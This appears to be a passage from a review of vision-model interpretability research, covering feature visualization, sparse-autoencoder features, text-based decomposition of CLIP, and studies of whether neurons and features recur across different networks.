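Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, show how the two changes work together. For each photograph, they picked the six neurons or features that contributed most to the classifier's decision and used MACO to make an image that activates them. Then they measured how often the classifier gave that image the same top category as the photograph.

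| Classifier | From neurons | From autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

Transformers required a different optimization target in addition to MACO. For convolutional networks, the autoencoder made the images worse, possibly because it loses information that the neurons already represented well.

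The jump for transformers may exaggerate the difference in clarity. If a transformer spreads the evidence for a category over hundreds of neurons, any six of them carry little of it, however good the image is, while six features can carry much more. Even with the 99% result, the image and the photograph produced quite different activations in the network. Their similarity was 0.44 out of a maximum of 1, up from 0.11 with neurons.

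Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, found a similar contrast inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Images for one raw channel mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur. The optimization had raised the channel's activation to 14.3, well above the usual 3 to 5, so the search had not failed. Several autoencoder features gave much clearer images. One produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its dataset examples had no object in common but shared that diagonal layout, which few people would have noticed from the photographs alone.

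Without a starting picture, however, all their searches produced only noise. They made the starting picture by having the generator draw with the same feature amplified, so the result depends on what the feature makes the generator draw. They tuned their settings on 30 channels and 30 features, then judged the images by eye.

### Describing CLIP's parts in words

Because CLIP compares pictures with text, parts of the model can be described with text instead of images. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this approach. In a CLIP transformer, the final representation of a picture is essentially a sum of what each attention head and each layer adds to it, so each part can be compared with captions separately. If a picture's match with "a photo of a beach" is 0.30, for example, one head might supply 0.18 of it,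 another 0.05 and all the rest 0.07.

For each attention head, the researchers searched a large pool of short descriptions for the ones that best account for how its output varies between pictures. Some heads specialized in colours, shapes or places. Most of the direct contribution to the model's output came from the last few attention layers. The researchers could then make the classifier more reliable by removing a head that supplied a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird.

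The method needs no optimized image, so high-frequency noise can't spoil it. But it can only find properties that someone has put into words. It also measures only what a head adds directly to the output, so a head that prepares information for later layers may look unimportant.

### Faults of the new features

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how long researchers make the feature list and how many features they allow to be active at once, and there are no agreed values for vision transformers. A longer list may split "dog" into breeds, so researchers can infer little about the network from the number of features found. Autoencoders also don't fully reconstruct the activations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variation unexplained, and that remainder may contain features too.

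A more basic problem is that the features can change even when the network doesn't. Fel et al. reported in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that identical autoencoders trained on similar data can learn very different lists of features. A feature that appears in one run but not another may reflect the run more than the network. They proposed tying each feature's direction to mixtures of real activations, which makes the lists more stable.

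A typical feature is also not necessarily much better than a typical neuron. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* found that changing a unit had a specific effect on CLIP's output for about 10% to 15% of units, whether they were neurons or features. Features were still useful because there are thousands more of them to choose from.

### The move to language models

Sparse autoencoders matured mostly on language models. Olah left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, and his new team worked mainly on those models. Optimized inputs didn't carry over well, because a word can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which a program uses the gradient to guess which words to swap and then tests each candidate. Most work on language models relies instead on searching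 real text for dataset examples. So for several years, much of the field's effort went into models that better image visualization would not have helped explain.

### Has the failure on the largest CLIP models been explained?

The later work suggests why Goh and colleagues had trouble in 2021, but it doesn't establish the cause. Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 method lets high-frequency patterns through in newer networks, and RN50x64's greater depth and larger input could both have made this worse.

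None of these studies ran its method on RN50x64. Ghiasi and colleagues visualized only two CLIP transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and Fel and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet. MACO could succeed on RN50x64 without showing what caused the high-frequency noise, because fixing the magnitudes would hide the noise whatever its cause. A better test would be to run the 2017 recipe on the CLIP models between RN50 and RN50x64, vary the input size separately, and measure when the fine waves start to dominate the images.

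## Which features reappear from one network to the next?

Newer methods can make readable images of features in newer networks, but this doesn't establish whether those networks contain the same features as older ones. The answer affects how much work it takes to study each new network. In the best case Olah and colleagues imagined, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and use it to study any network. If features mostly don't recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models stop changing every year.

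### Same feature, same neuron or same circuit

"Two networks learned the same thing" can mean any of three claims:

- Both networks represent the same feature, such as a curve at a certain angle.
- Each network has a single neuron for that feature.
- Both networks compute the feature with the same circuit, meaning similar weights between similar earlier features.

Two layers can hold the same information without having the same concept detectors. Bau and colleagues showed this by replacing the neurons in a layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of them, which kept all the layer's information but removed most of its concept detectors.

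Comparing single neurons can miss features that two networks share. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each of four independent features with equal variance, and a neuron in another network adds all four together. That neuron's correlation with each of the four separate neurons is 1/√4, or 0.5. It looks like a poor match for all of them, although the second network may represent the same four features across several neurons.

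### Four copies of AlexNet

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a network almost identical to AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, starting each from different random weights. Their top-1 accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. Because the networks had the same size and training data, the experiment tests only how much the features depend on the random start.

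They ran the validation photographs through the copies and computed the correlation between neurons in the same layer of different copies. Correlation measures whether two neurons' activations rise and fall together, whatever their overall strength. A neuron with activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs correlates perfectly with one whose activations are 10, 20 and 30.

The researchers then paired the neurons in two ways. Suppose two neurons in copy 1, A and B, have these correlations with two neurons in copy 2:

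| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If neurons can share a partner, A and B are both paired with X. If each needs its own partner, the pairs with the highest total correlation are A with X and B with Y, so B's correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest that this drop happens when, for example, one copy uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five.

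The best pairs were nearly perfect matches, but many neurons had no good partner. This was the share of neurons in one copy without a match above 0.5 in another:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Even with the same design and data, most single neurons in the last three convolutional layers did not reappear. The choice of correlation as the measure doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers used mutual information, which can also detect relationships that correlation misses.

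They also tried to predict each neuron in one copy from as few neurons as possible in the other. In the second layer, predictions from an average of 2.5 neurons were almost as accurate as predictions that could use all 256, with an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372. In the first layer, predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons, and limiting the number raised the error more, from 0.170 to 0.235. Li and colleagues concluded that the copies learn similar small groups of features but divide each group among their neurons differently.

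The evidence supports this explanation only in the first two layers. In the other three, predictions were poor even when based on every neuron, and the researchers did not fully understand why. Those layers may contain different features, or the same features in a form that the method could not recover.

### Curve detectors in four designs

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These networks differ in design and range from about 7 million to about 140 million parameters and from 8 to 50 layers, so the two features don't depend on a particular size or depth. The team also saw a couple of simple features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

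This was an informal comparison. The team showed a few neurons from each network side by side, without measuring how similar they were.

They did not think that correlations like those in the AlexNet study could settle the matter either. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated, because most of the fur in ImageNet photographs is probably on animals. A better test would first establish what each neuron detects in its own network. For curves, a researcher could repeat the InceptionV1 drawn-curve experiments on VGG19 and ResNet.

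To show that the circuits also match, researchers would have to find corresponding features in several layers of several networks, then check whether the weights between them form the same pattern. In InceptionV1, for example, the positive weights between early and final curve detectors lie along a curve. Matching activations aren't enough, because two networks could detect the same curves with different weights. The team had not done such a comparison when it proposed in 2020 that circuits recur.

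### Rosetta neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matching neurons in networks that differ in design and training. Their models included a ResNet-50 trained with labels, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, and two types of model trained on images alone, DINO and MAE. They also used image generators, which helped them visualize the matches. The method has four steps:

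1. Make 1,600 images with a generator and run them through the other networks.
2. Resize the neurons' grids of activations to the same size and compute correlations over all images and positions. Unlike in the AlexNet study, matching neurons can be in different layers.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Keep the generator's neurons that have a partner in every other network, and group those that respond to much the same thing.

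The third step removes many one-sided matches. If the rule allowed only the single closest match, A and X in the earlier example would stay paired. B would have no partner, because its closest match is X, but X's closest match is A.

The method typically found around 50 shared concepts for a set of images, such as pictures of one dog breed. The concepts included parts of objects, colours, outlines and shading. That is few for networks with thousands of neurons, but the count covers only a narrow range of images and excludes any concept missing from even one network.

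The researchers also edited images by lowering the target activations of a few matched neurons and searching for a generated image that fit those targets. One edit removed the beer from a glass. This supports their interpretation of the generator's neurons, but it doesn't test what the matching neurons do in a classifier.

The method can also match neurons because of things that usually appear together. In a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, neurons in both DINO and a generator were active where the tongue would normally be. Their activations matched, but "tongue" did not accurately describe what they detected.

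### Matches in models with up to 5 billion parameters

In a 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues used a similar method on much larger vision models. They generated 50,000 images and applied a stricter rule, keeping only pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of matched neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons.

Larger networks have more neurons, which could produce more matches by chance. The researchers tested this by repeating the search on untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. In trained networks, the growth also disappeared when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer came from corresponding images. The matches therefore depend on what the networks learned and on both networks processing the same images.

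They also tested whether generated images gave misleading results. For a CLIP-style model and DINOv2, generated images produced about 93% as many matches as photographs, and the two sets of matched neurons largely overlapped.

DINOv3 was an exception to the trend, as its number of matches did not rise steadily with size. Its training keeps some internal statistics close to their earlier values, and the researchers suspect that this changes how the model organizes features among neurons. If they are right, the training method can affect which neurons recur even when models have similar designs.

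The study compared models of about the same size, then repeated the comparison at larger sizes. It therefore shows that large models have neurons in common with each other, but not whether they keep the features of smaller models. Testing that would require matching a small model directly with a large one.

### One list of features for three models

If networks divide features among their neurons differently, it makes sense to compare extracted features rather than neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of three models: a vision transformer (ViT) trained with ImageNet labels, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which learns from captions as CLIP does.

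Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share a list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the program picks one model at random, turns its activations into a list of active features, and uses that list to rebuild the activations of all three models. The loss is

Σ_j ‖x_j − D_j z_i‖

where z_i is the list computed from the chosen model i, D_j is the decoder for model j and x_j is that model's actual activations. The sum runs over all three models. A feature lowers the loss most if it helps to rebuild all of them.

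The researchers found that features computed from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others. This suggests that the models share some information, but not how many individual features they share. To measure that, the researchers counted the image patches on which each model activated a feature and computed a score called firing entropy:

−(1 / log 3) · Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is model i's share of all the feature's activations.

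| DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT | Firing entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patches | 100 patches | 100 patches | 1 |
| 100 patches | 100 patches | 0 patches | 0.63 |
| 100 patches | 0 patches | 0 patches | 0 |

More than 1,000 features scored about 1. Another group scored around 0.6, as one would expect for features shared by only two models. Few scored below 0.2.

A score of 1 doesn't prove that the models activate a feature on the same patches, because each could activate it on a different set of 100 patches. The researchers also measured how often all three activated it on the same patch. For about the first 100 features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. The averages were much lower, at 27% of activations for DINOv2, 33% for the ordinary transformer and 34% for SigLIP.

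The more often a feature was active in all three models at once, the more it tended to contribute to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63. Thasarathan and colleagues took this as a sign that the most important features are the most widely shared. But some of the correlation probably arises because a feature that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three models, and its higher average activation increases its measured contribution.

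The loss rewards shared features, so the autoencoder may exaggerate how much the models have in common. To check this, the researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each model and looked for features with similar directions. They found matches for 38% of the shared autoencoder's features in the ordinary transformer, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP, compared with none for randomly generated directions. A feature without a match may still be real, because even autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

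Curves were among the features all three models shared. The researchers used MACO to make an image of this feature for each model, and all three images showed curves, though DINOv2 responded more strongly to large ones.

Other features appeared in only one model. DINOv2 had features for lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and these may come from its training on different views of the same image. SigLIP had features that responded both to how something looks and to related text.

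### Neurons that differ between versions of CLIP

In the original CLIP models, too, a feature can have its own neuron in one version but not in another. OpenAI's researchers found a Donald Trump neuron and an Australia neuron in every version they examined, but a United Kingdom neuron in only some. In the others, a Europe neuron seemed to cover the United Kingdom. Some versions had several neurons for different parts of Africa, while others seemed to have just one for the whole continent.

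All these versions learned from the same captioned pictures, so differences in data can't explain the variation. The variation also doesn't seem to depend only on how often a place appears in the data. The researchers suggest that neurons vary more for places that fall within a broader category, as the United Kingdom does within Europe. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no similar broader category. This resembles the AlexNet result, in which copies learned similar groups of features but divided them differently.

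A missing neuron doesn't mean that a version can't recognize the United Kingdom, because a combination of neurons can represent it instead.

The training data also affects which neurons recur. OpenAI collected CLIP's pictures in 2019, and the researchers thought pictures collected in 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

### Where researchers looked

The table shows where the studies found five kinds of neuron or feature. A dash means that no study reports a specific search for that combination. "Extracted" means that researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, so it may not have a neuron of its own.

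| Network | Edges or lines | Curves | Parts of objects | Polysemantic neurons | Multimodal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and close relatives | found | found informally | found | mentioned briefly | — |
| InceptionV1 | found | found and tested in detail | found | found | absent in the one neuron compared |
| VGG | — | found informally | counted only with other concepts | — | — |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | — | found informally | found by matching | — | — |
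| CLIP | extracted | — | found by matching | found | found in every version examined |
| DINOv2 and ordinary ViT | extracted | extracted | extracted | found in DINOv2 by a language model | — |
| SigLIP | — | extracted | extracted | — | extracted |

The gaps for edges matter least, because researchers generally accept that the first layers of vision models learn edge detectors. Researchers have found curve detectors in the widest range of designs, but they have extensively tested only InceptionV1's.

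The gaps for polysemantic neurons in the VGG and ResNet rows are probably due to a lack of research. The column for multimodal neurons is harder to interpret. Features that combine appearance and text turned up in CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from captions, so captions may well be the reason. But the evidence that older networks lack these features comes from a single InceptionV1 neuron. The search for Rosetta neurons doesn't settle this, because it used generated pictures of things like dogs and churches but no pictures of their written names.

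### Do people find what they look for?

Someone who already knows what a curve detector looks like may find one in any network. If one neuron in a hundred looks roughly like a curve detector by chance, a layer of 480 will contain about five. Olah and colleagues' comparison across four network designs does little to rule this out, because they knew which features they wanted to find and did not report how many neurons they examined or rejected.

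Some versions of CLIP have no United Kingdom neuron, which is mildly reassuring because it shows that the researchers did not find every neuron they might have expected. But they identified the neurons they did find by inspection, and could easily have missed one with a less obvious response.

Automatic matching is less open to this objection because the program can pair neurons before anyone names a feature. Li and colleagues also reported the neurons without good partners, which were the majority in three of the five layers. In *Rosetta Neurons*, people named the concepts only after the program had found them, so the objection still applies to the names even if the matches are real.

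The 2026 study has the strongest controls, because it ran the same search on untrained networks and scrambled inputs. Dravid and colleagues also tested the language model that judged whether neurons had a single meaning. They showed it the 20 images that most activated a neuron, then asked it to pick out the activating images from ten new ones. It classified 79% of the new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But the five activating images ranked just below the first 20, and the other five came from the bottom half of the ranking, so this was another test of extreme activations.

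None of these controls rules out similar training data as the reason the same features reappear. Many of the networks learned from ImageNet, which contains many images of dogs, and would probably develop dog detectors for that reason alone. The curve detectors in networks trained on Places365 are more informative because those networks learned from different photographs, though the comparison was informal.
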